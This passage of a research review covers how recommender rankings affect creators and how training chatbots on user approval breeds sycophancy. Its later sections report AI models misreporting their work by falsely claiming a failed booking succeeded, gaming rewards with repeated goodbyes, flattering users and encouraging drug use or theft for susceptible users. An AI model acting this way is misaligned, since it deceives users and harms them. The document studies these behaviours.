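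In numerical tests, the best policy earned 10% to 25% more over time than a myopic rule that gave every view to the most capable creator. The gap was largest when the creators were about equally capable. A rule that favoured creators with fewer followers cut the gap to 5% to 10%, and one that ranked creators partly by how many followers they gained per view came close to the best policy. Wang and colleagues chose parameters that gave both kinds of creator room to grow, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much a real platform would gain.

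Their screen also protects revenue rather than users. Creators in the model never quit, so denying them views does no further harm, and a single capability score represents a creator's appeal to all users. In the example with 210 users, the niche creator's average value per user is 0.28 and the broad creator's is 0.87, so a screen based on averages could easily reject the niche creator, on whom the small group depends.

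### How realistic the models are

Both matching models assume that the platform knows everyone's tastes and that these never change. In practice, feedback loops can hide niche interests, which would make it harder to see that a creator like B matters. The platform would also have to guess each creator's threshold. If B in the opening example actually needed 25 views and the platform supplied 20, some users would get worse matches and B would still leave. Mladenov and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin. In this example, the margin would sacrifice little value, since giving B 30 views would still leave a total of 99 per week.

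Permanent exit is a stronger assumption. Suppose that whenever a creator like B quits, a similar one eventually arrives, and niche users then come back. If each newcomer stays for 20 weeks before quitting, supporting them is worthwhile only if the platform would otherwise wait more than about a week for a replacement. A popular platform that steadily attracts new creators might therefore lose little by letting them quit, although the creators would fare badly. Huttenlocher and colleagues report that a slow arrival of new users does not change their main results much, but that finding does not cover fast replacement of creators.

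The total collapse in the six-user example also depends on strict rules about leaving. If users accepted a single creator instead of insisting on two, all six would stay with the mixed creator, and engagement would settle at 4.8 instead of zero. If the music creator quit one period before the sport creator was due to, the sport creator would pick up enough viewers to survive, and engagement would settle at about 6.7. Having creators leave all at once also exaggerates the harm from having too many of them, because if they left one at a time, their viewers would move to the creators who remained.

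The random cases with the worst results are also unusual in that every user needs more than half of all the creators on the platform. Someone on a large video app sees a tiny fraction of its creators and would hardly notice if most of the others left. The danger seems greater in a small community, a minority language or a specialist subject, where a few people supply most of the content.

User-centric matching looks better under other assumptions. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues, in which users lose little when they get their best matches, even though creators compete for attention. Creators in that model benefit when users enjoy their content, whereas Huttenlocher and colleagues assume that creators care only about audience size. Platforms also don't always give users their best matches. Wang and colleagues note that TikTok deliberately shows users some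 emerging creators.

### Evidence that departures spread

Viability thresholds are plausible for people who make a living from their content. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 report in The Economist that YouTube creators need about a million views to earn $2,000 from their share of advertising revenue. At that rate, an income of $24,000 a year requires 12 million views. Subscriptions and tips can lower the threshold by bringing in more money per viewer, and hobbyists may need hardly any audience. A website that loses readers to AI answers could face a similar threshold.

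The models also predict that one departure can lead to others. Huttenlocher and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Xie of what happened when a star streamer left the streaming platform Twitch. People produced and watched less in the categories closest to the star's, and smaller streamers with similar content put in less effort.

This supports the idea that users and creators depend on each other. If users never left, as Mladenov and colleagues assume, a departing star's viewers would all move to other creators, who would then have more reason to produce. The drop in viewing on Twitch suggests some people watched less or went elsewhere, which better fits a model where both sides can leave. But smaller streamers may also have reduced their effort because they had less competition. They cut back instead of quitting, and creators can also respond to a change in their audience by changing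 what they make, which neither matching model includes.

The Twitch study provides less evidence about how departures begin. In the models, a small creator leaves because the ranking sends them too few viewers. A star already has a large audience and may leave for other reasons, such as a better offer from another company. Losing a star also affects far more people than losing someone with a few hundred viewers, so the departure of a small creator could have much weaker knock-on effects.

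Huttenlocher and colleagues also describe Neil Young's departure from Spotify in January 2022, for reasons unrelated to its recommendations. He had 2.4 million followers there, and the company soon lost $4 billion in market value. The researchers attribute the fall in value to lost engagement and say that many independent artists who shared his listeners also lost some of their audience. But share prices also reflect the wider market and investors' expectations, so the fall is weak evidence about what listeners did. The researchers present the last step in their account, that fans of those smaller artists leave too, only as plausible.

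An experiment that randomised creators instead of viewers would provide better evidence. A platform could guarantee some small creators an audience for several months, then compare how many of them and how many in a control group were still producing a year later. To find out whether departures spread, it would also have to follow the former viewers of creators who left.

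## How do engagement rewards change what creators make?

Creators who stay on a platform can respond to its ranking by changing what they put in each post or how often they post. In formal models, this response can leave users worse off than a random feed would, and very accurate matching can discourage people from posting at all. In experiments on live platforms, creators posted more when they got more attention, although the increases were small. There is much less evidence about whether rankings change the kind of content people make.

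### Why clickbait and quality can rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each make one post and compete to have the platform recommend it. A creator chooses the post's quality, q, and its amount of clickbait, b, which covers any cheap trick that attracts engagement, such as a sensational title or an insult. In the simplest version of the model:

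Engagement = q + b

Value to the user = q − b/t + a

Cost to the creator = q + g × b

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, and a is the value to the user of a post made with no effort, compared with doing something else. A unit of clickbait costs the creator g, which is always less than a unit of quality costs. A recommendation is worth 1 to the creator. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those worth at least zero to the user, who would leave rather than look at anything worse.

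Suppose a user will accept up to one unit of clickbait in a post with no quality, and each further unit has to be matched by a unit of quality to keep the user from leaving. A creator who wants to outrank a rival adds clickbait first because it takes less effort than quality. Beyond one unit, the creator has to add both, so a post with 1.5 units of clickbait has a quality of 0.5, and one with 1.8 units has a quality of 0.8. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality never falls as clickbait rises if all users have the same tolerance for clickbait and adding it takes some effort.

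With two creators, the model gives these results once neither can gain by changing strategy:

| Ranking | Cost of clickbait (g) | Average quality users see | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | Any | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random ranking because creators add clickbait until it cancels nearly all the value of their posts. Random ranking gives creators no reason to work hard or use clickbait, so users get posts that took no effort but are still worth 1.

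Immorlica and colleagues prove that random ranking is better for users than engagement ranking whenever users are alike and effortless posts have some value to them, as may be true of casual photos from friends. If effortless posts are worth nothing to them, users get no value under either ranking. Engagement ranking can be better when users differ moderately in their tolerance for clickbait, because a post mild enough for the less tolerant users leaves the others with some value.

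In the table, average quality also falls as clickbait becomes harder to produce, because creators have less left to put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make the formulas easier to game. In this example, however, publishing the formula would raise quality without helping users. Users get slightly more value when clickbait is harder to produce, even though they see less quality, because some of the winning posts contain less clickbait than users would tolerate.

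Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, as one constructed example shows. In it, users fall into many groups with very different tolerances, so each creator can realistically win only one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. When users are alike, ranking by engagement always produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted pattern in real posts using a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their feeds by how angry the author seemed. The researchers used anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Anger and likes had a weak positive correlation, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. However, likes are a poor measure of quality because angry tweets could attract more of them without being any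 better. In the ranked feed, the correlation was only 0.09 among political tweets and 0.05 among the rest, so the overall correlation is probably due in part to political tweets being both angrier and more popular.

In the model, users can judge a post before they open it. Real clickbait works because people can't judge it before opening it, so a creator may get away with more of it than the model predicts, until people stop trusting the feed.

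### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family. The Wall Street Journal described the consequences in 2021, using leaked internal documents. Under the new scoring, a like was worth 1 point and a substantial comment 30. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A political party in Poland told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to about 80% negative.

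This fits the clickbait model, since a provocative post is an easy way to get comments. But publishers and political parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for what they posted, and Facebook changed the ranking for all of them at once, which left no comparison group. Facebook meant the change to improve people's experience, so a company can encourage worse content even by rewarding a type of engagement it considers valuable.

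### How often creators post

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, keep each creator's topic and quality fixed and let creators choose how many posts to make. A creator's share of a user's views is:

x × e^(βw) / (the sum of the same term over all creators)

Here x is the number of posts, w is how much the user likes that creator's content, from 0 to 1, and β is how precisely the platform matches users to content they like. A lower β means more exploration, and when β is 0, the platform ignores relevance and creators get views in proportion to how much they post.

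Suppose two creators compete for 1,000 views a week from similar users, who value creator A at 0.9 and creator B at 0.5. Each post costs its creator as much as 50 views are worth. Both then make the same number of posts, and the formula gives:

| Precision β | A's share of views | Posts per week by both creators | Average user satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 69% | 8.6 | 0.78 |
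| 5 | 88% | 4.2 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.7 | 0.89 |

When recommendations are highly precise, creator A gets nearly all the views and creator B gets almost none, regardless of how much either posts. Neither gains much from another post, so both post less. Yao and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tastes, greater precision always raises users' current satisfaction but, beyond some point, always reduces creators' total output.

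In this model, user satisfaction depends only on how well views match tastes, so it would stay the same if every creator posted ten times as much. When β is 0, the two creators in the example spend effort worth 500 views a week trying to post more than each other. The researchers argue that a platform needs a steady supply of new posts to keep its users, but they represent this need by adding the number of posts, times a chosen weight, to user satisfaction.

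In simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, Yao and colleagues set the weight on creators' output at 0.5 and searched for the best amount of exploration. The combined score was more than 20% higher than with nearly exact matching, but a smaller weight on output would have favoured less exploration. The best settings explored more for users who liked many creators, since those users lose little from a less precise match. Yao and colleagues did not test the method on a live platform. They report that views and output are positively correlated on Instagram but withhold the details under a non-disclosure agreement.

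*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024), by the same lead author, describes a related method for a different problem, in which creators crowd around mainstream tastes and neglect smaller groups. The platform considers a larger pool of creators for users it serves badly, so that more creators discover an audience among them. In a three-week live test on a large short-video platform, likes per view rose by 1.13% and the number of active creators rose slightly. These gains may not reflect a change in what creators made, because three weeks gives them little time to change topic and the larger pool could have improved recommendations by itself.

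### What creators do with more attention

Facebook has tried to estimate which creators would post more if they got more attention. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning used to support niche creators, that a slightly worse match today can be worthwhile if it keeps content coming. This works only for creators who post more when people react to their posts, and some do not.

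To find the responsive producers, Facebook randomly chose 2% of all producers and showed their posts to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than another random 2%, and they posted 0.19% more. For someone who posts ten times a week, that is about one extra post a year.

Such a small average could hide a few producers who respond strongly, so the team trained three models:

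1. One model learned to predict how much a producer posts with the extra attention, from information such as audience size and previous activity.
2. Another learned to predict how much a producer posts without it. Subtracting this prediction from the first gives an estimated effect for each producer.
3. The last model learned to predict that estimated effect from the same information, so that Facebook could score producers who were not in the experiment.

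When the researchers divided producers by one of the most important predictors, posting rose by 1.5% (±1.1) in the more responsive group and by 0.11% (±0.17) in the other. They call the difference statistically significant but do not say what the margins represent. If these are 95% margins, the difference is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

Facebook put the scores into its feed ranking and kept a small group of producers on an average score so that it could retrain the model. Lada and colleagues do not report whether users became better off. The model predicts how much a producer will post but not the quality of the posts, although the researchers suggest ways to add it.

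Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, found a larger response among small creators on an Asian short-video platform in 2022. The platform raised the ranking of videos by randomly chosen creators. Among creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of the total, those chosen got 266% more exposure than the control group, made 5.87% more videos and gained new followers almost four times as fast. The effect on output was larger for small creators who were already relatively popular. Hu, Huang and Zhang report in the full paper that quality did not fall, but in a conference abstract that it rose.

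Even here, creators who got more than three times as much exposure made only about one extra video for every 17. The true effect may be smaller, because creators compete for the same viewers and some of the extra views may have been taken from creators in the control group. Facebook's estimate is less affected by this problem because most of the views that its boosted producers gained must have come from the 96% of producers who were in neither group.

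We can learn little from either result about creators who are close to quitting. A creator who needs 100 views to continue may respond weakly to an increase from 1,000 to 3,000 views but strongly to a fall from 120 to 80.

Supporting small creators can also reduce viewing. In a separate experiment, the platform hid half of small creators' videos from randomly chosen viewers, who watched 0.33% more on average. Less active viewers watched more, while active viewers, who seem to value variety, watched less. A company that judged the change by total watch time would keep it, even though it would make the service worse for its most active viewers and shrink small creators' audiences.

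Yao and colleagues cite a 2024 field experiment by Zeng and colleagues, which found that recommending popular creators increased viewing on a large video platform but could reduce the amount of new content. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zeng and colleagues, which found that creators made more videos when other users encouraged them.

*Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a LinkedIn feed-ranking model that accounts for how much a creator would benefit from a viewer's reaction as well as how much the viewer would enjoy the post. According to the paper, online experiments benefited hundreds of thousands of creators without making the feed worse for viewers.

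### Newcomers and top earners

Competition for a fixed reward can discourage people from starting. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) studies platforms that rank creators by quality and pay them by rank. Suppose three equally able creators compete, the best two earn 0.5 each, and producing content of quality q costs q. In equilibrium, the creators vary their quality between 0 and 0.5 and break even on average.

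If a fourth creator joins and the prizes stay the same, the newcomer has to beat two of three rivals instead of one of two. Quality of 0.4 still costs 0.40 but now earns only 0.29 on average. The newcomer can at best break even, by producing nothing or by matching the highest quality. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds more generally if the established creators don't change what they do and the prizes don't grow. If the platform instead divides the reward in proportion to quality, a newcomer can profit only if they make low-quality content cheaply enough.

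These barriers can protect quality. Without them, more and more creators would split the same reward, and each share would support less effort. Zhu and colleagues show that charging an entry fee and adding it to the prizes could raise quality further. They have no data on how real creators would respond, and a fee would also keep out talented people who could not afford it.

Creators' earnings are very unequal. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, analysed monthly earnings on Patreon, where fans pay creators directly. Patreon brings creators few new viewers, so the researchers used earnings there as a rough measure of the attention creators get elsewhere. Among creators whose only other platform was YouTube, average earnings were $250 a month and the median was $47.

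The researchers describe the top of the earnings distribution with an exponent α, where a lower α means more concentrated earnings. On Instagram, α fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. This raises the share of top earners who make at least ten times the cut-off for that group, which is 10^(1 − α), from 8% to 14%. Earnings also became more concentrated on YouTube, Twitch and Facebook.

The change could be due to greater use of algorithmic recommendations, but also to differences in who joined Patreon or how readily their fans paid. Strauss and colleagues also had to estimate many missing earnings, because creators with more paying subscribers were less likely to disclose theirs.

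A few videos can get most of the views without the same creators winning every time. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compares the short-video app Kuaishou with a platform for longer videos. Views are more unequal across videos on Kuaishou, but they also vary more between videos by the same creator. Ordinary creators therefore have a better chance of an occasional hit, though their income may be less predictable.

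### Does the feed pick worse posts, or do creators make them?

A feed can get worse because the ranking selects worse posts from the same supply or because creators respond to the ranking by making worse posts. Suppose a feed's average quality score falls from 60 to 50 in a year. If analysts apply this year's ranking formula to last year's posts and get an average of 54, selection accounts for 6 points of the fall and changes in the posts account for the other 4. Those 4 points may have causes other than the ranking, such as an election or new editing software.

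Experiments on viewers can miss creators' response entirely. In the clickbait example with g = 0, quality and clickbait rise together, so ranking existing posts by quality puts them in the same order as ranking them by engagement. An A/B test on viewers would find no difference. But if the platform switched everyone to quality ranking, creators would have no reason to keep using clickbait, and the average value to users would eventually rise from 0 to 1.67.

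There is stronger evidence that engagement rankings change which posts people see than that they change what creators make. When Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group of viewers, that group had the same supply of posts as everyone else, so the early rise in activity came from what the feed selected. Evidence that rankings change the kind of posts people make comes mainly from what publishers and political parties told Facebook after 2018. The Twitter survey adds a little evidence, since angry tweets also had more likes in the chronological feed, where the engagement ranking had not selected them. But users' choices about whom to follow could produce the same pattern.

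The experiments that gave creators more attention cannot show how engagement rewards change what creators make, because they promoted creators' posts whether or not the posts contained clickbait. A direct test would randomly assign creators to different ranking formulas and compare what they made. Creators may also change their style more than the small increases in output suggest, since rewriting a headline takes far less work than making another video.

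## How does training on user approval change a chatbot?

Training a chatbot on a new reward changes the content directly because the chatbot writes its own answers, whereas a feed's reward can change what people make only if creators notice it and respond. OpenAI and Meta have both trained chatbots on approval signals from users. People usually approve of helpful answers, but they may also reward sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

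### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

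Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and it had not explicitly told testers to look for it. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

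By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a later, longer post on 2 May, it says the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

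An invented example shows how adding thumbs ratings to the reward could change which answers training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while the ratings score the agreeable answer 0.5 higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.14. If they make up 40%, the agreeable answer leads by 0.02, so training favors it even though neither signal has changed.

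OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its posts reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early and publish each update's known limitations. In the first post, it said it was revising how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

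The update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI released no retention figures, so the episode can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot loses users over months. It does show that a developer can withdraw a model within days even though it did well on user approval in a small test.

A developer can measure sycophancy before launch and still release a model that scores worse than its predecessor. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Grok 4 gave sycophantic answers 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it did not, although xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. Its training included human feedback, but the card does not explain the increase. In the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI says it lowers the reward for answers that a judging model considers harmful,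 and it lists sycophancy among the harms it assesses.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Users or raters don't have to favour agreement strongly for training to have a large effect. RLHF usually balances two aims, which are to raise the reward and to stay close to the answers that the base model would give. A number β sets how much it costs to move away from the base model. The best policy under this trade-off is:

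π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, and π₀ is the base model's probability of giving that answer. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide the results by their total to make them add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger pressure to raise the reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief. The base model gives an agreeable answer 30% of the time and a correction 70% of the time. The agreeable answer has a reward 0.4 higher, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies its weight relative to the correction by exp(0.4 / 0.2), or about 7.4. Its new probability is:

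(0.30 × 7.4) / (0.30 × 7.4 + 0.70) ≈ 0.76

The same reward advantage has very different effects at other values of β:

| β | Probability of the agreeable answer |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers the first of two answers is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeable answer about 60% of the time. In this example, that fairly mild preference is enough to turn the agreeable answer from an occasional one into the usual one.

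The result also depends on how often the base model already agrees with the user. If it had agreed only 1% of the time and corrected the user otherwise, the same training would have raised agreement to only about 7%, because training amplifies the agreement that is already there.

### When agreement rises

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when this kind of training increases agreement with false beliefs. For a given prompt, agreement rises if the average of exp(r / β) is higher across the base model's possible agreeing answers than across its correcting ones. Here r is an answer's reward, and a larger β means weaker pressure to maximize reward. When that pressure is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

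When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few answers with very high rewards can determine whether a model becomes more agreeable. Suppose every correction earns 0.2, while nine in ten agreeable answers earn 0 and the tenth, which is exceptionally charming, earns 1. Agreeable answers then earn less on average, at 0.1. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, gentle training (β = 1) lowers this slightly to 29%, but stronger training (β = 0.2) raises it to 71%. A developer who tested only gentle training would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce agreement too.

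Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without teaching the reward model to favour it. Suppose agreeable answers beat nine in ten corrections 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth are so good that they win 99% of the time. Agreement then wins about 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections have a slightly higher average reward under the Bradley-Terry formula, because a 99% win rate implies a reward gap more than nine times as large as a 60% win rate does.

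Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake than to answers that correct it. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting answers for each question. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

They then tried another way of optimising for the reward, which was to have a model write several answers to each question and keep the one that scored highest. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the reward favoured it, and less common on the rest. This supports the theory, but also means that optimising these rewards would make answers more truthful on most of the questions. However, to generate the answers for scoring, the researchers instructed a model either to agree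 or to correct, and real answers are often less clear-cut. Companies may also use quite different reward models from the public ones.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's level, so that training changes as little else as possible. In the example with a reward advantage of 0.4, the penalty is also 0.4, and the probability of agreement stays at 0.30. The penalty does not reduce agreement already present in the base model. It also requires reliably detecting false beliefs and agreement with them during training, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

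### How much do people favour agreement?

The theory depends on raters favouring answers that agree with the user when agreeing is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this in three public datasets where people chose between answers. They used an AI judge, checked against human labels, to score how far each answer agreed with the user.

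| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The researchers, who work at Meta, consider the preference weak. They found that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a correct factual claim. They conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people teach chatbots to flatter them.

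But a weak preference may still matter once training amplifies it. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, close to the 60% in the worked example. The comparison is only rough, because much of that agreement was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model could still learn from deserved agreement that agreement is good in general, but they did not train a model on the data to find out.

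Who rates the answers also seems to matter. For moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the difference was −2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistake in it. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings this way. The researchers have not tested the conjecture, and the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle it.

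*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or actions. Users who rated these conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than users did in general. But thumbs-ups were much rarer than usual where distorted value judgements or actions had apparently already occurred. This suggests that people may withdraw their approval later, after an immediate rating has entered the data.

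An AI judge can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they had a model write two scoring guides, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite, and trained a small model on each guide. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the guides that rewarded the values and 36.9% with the guides that rewarded their opposites. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000. With 20 values chosen at random, the direction of the gap varied.

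### Training on hearts at Meta

The most direct evidence from a deployed chatbot comes from Meta AI, whose users can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. They do this for about one answer in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it to train a chatbot alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and varied only the weight for hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

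| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts received | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People often give a heart to close a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average answer to get one, which explains the last row of the table. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

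Engineers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward through a feature that only tends to accompany good results. Approval and engagement can also conflict, since a chatbot that ends conversations early may get more hearts but less use.

The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,280. The researchers' calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user may give many hearts. The 9.7% gain was only just statistically significant under that assumption, so it is less certain than it looks.

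Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the answers they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. If 50% of users would otherwise return, that raises the share to about 52%. But people who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and come back more often. The paper doesn't report whether training on hearts changed retention, and the researchers note that retention is much harder to predict than an immediate reaction.

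### When only a few users reward bad answers

Average approval can also hide how a chatbot treats a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other models to play the users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. In each of several rounds, the simulated users rated the model's answers, and the researchers retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

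The researchers first made every simulated user reward bad behaviour in some situation:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge | Supporting the urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A booking fails without the user seeing it | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
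| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This part of the experiment is rather artificial, because few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging theft. The researchers therefore made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible. Each conversation began with background implying that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, or else that they made their own decisions.

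Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else sensible advice. Other differences in their backgrounds were enough to distinguish these users, even without an explicit description of them as gullible.

A developer could easily miss harmful behaviour that affects only a few users. If a model treated all of the susceptible 2% badly and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones. Public benchmarks are even less likely to reveal the problem because their prompts lack the background that triggers it. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on their models. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was susceptible, and when only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding ordinary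 safety data to the training improved the scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

These experiments used one or two exchanges per conversation. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, because a longer horizon might reward slower forms of manipulation. They found no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. All the models tested were small ones from 2024. It is not yet known what real users would reward.

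### When the model cannot tell users apart

A later experiment suggests that targeting depends on what information the model receives. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5, an older small model with 7 billion parameters, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from zero to half.

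Researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were to blame in a dispute. In half of the posts, other Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. The original model told 34% of these writers that they were not in the wrong. After training, this figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation. When there were no such users, it stayed at about 34%.

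The model still recognised fault at least as well as before. It reassured more of the people who were at fault and more of those who were blameless, so the gap between the two groups did not shrink. Asking the model to say if they were wrong gave writers at fault little protection, since reassurance still rose by 11 points with that request, compared with 13 without it.

When the researchers told the model during training which users wanted validation, it mostly targeted those users, as in the earlier experiment. It then reassured at least 96% of them, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else.

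A chatbot trained to maximise average approval can learn to validate everyone, even if most users prefer frankness. Suppose a quarter of users value validation 1.0 more than frankness, and the rest value frankness 0.2 more. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, validating everyone adds 0.25 to average approval from the first group and subtracts 0.15 from the second, so it earns more approval than being frank with everyone. A model that can recognise the first group earns even more by validating only them.

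A common sycophancy benchmark missed this effect too. Scores stayed within about 4 points of the original Qwen model's, while reassurance of people at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Zhang and colleagues also examined six publicly released models that other teams had trained for empathy. When people at fault asked for honesty, five of the six reassured them more often than their base models did, although other differences in training could explain that.

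### What differs from a feed

In the booking experiment, the model wrote a false confirmation for one person's trip, which a recommender could not have done because it selects from existing posts. A chatbot's content can also change faster than a feed's. Creators who got far more attention posted only slightly more over weeks or months, but Han and colleagues could change their chatbot's tone with one to two days of training.

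A new version of the model can also reach all users at once. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT when OpenAI released its sycophantic update. But OpenAI could restore the old version within about a day, while a platform whose feed has driven creators away can't bring them back as easily.

Feedback on one subject can affect answers on another, because the same model writes them all. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour often spread to situations outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues used training conversations in Chinese, yet the effect appeared in replies to English posts.

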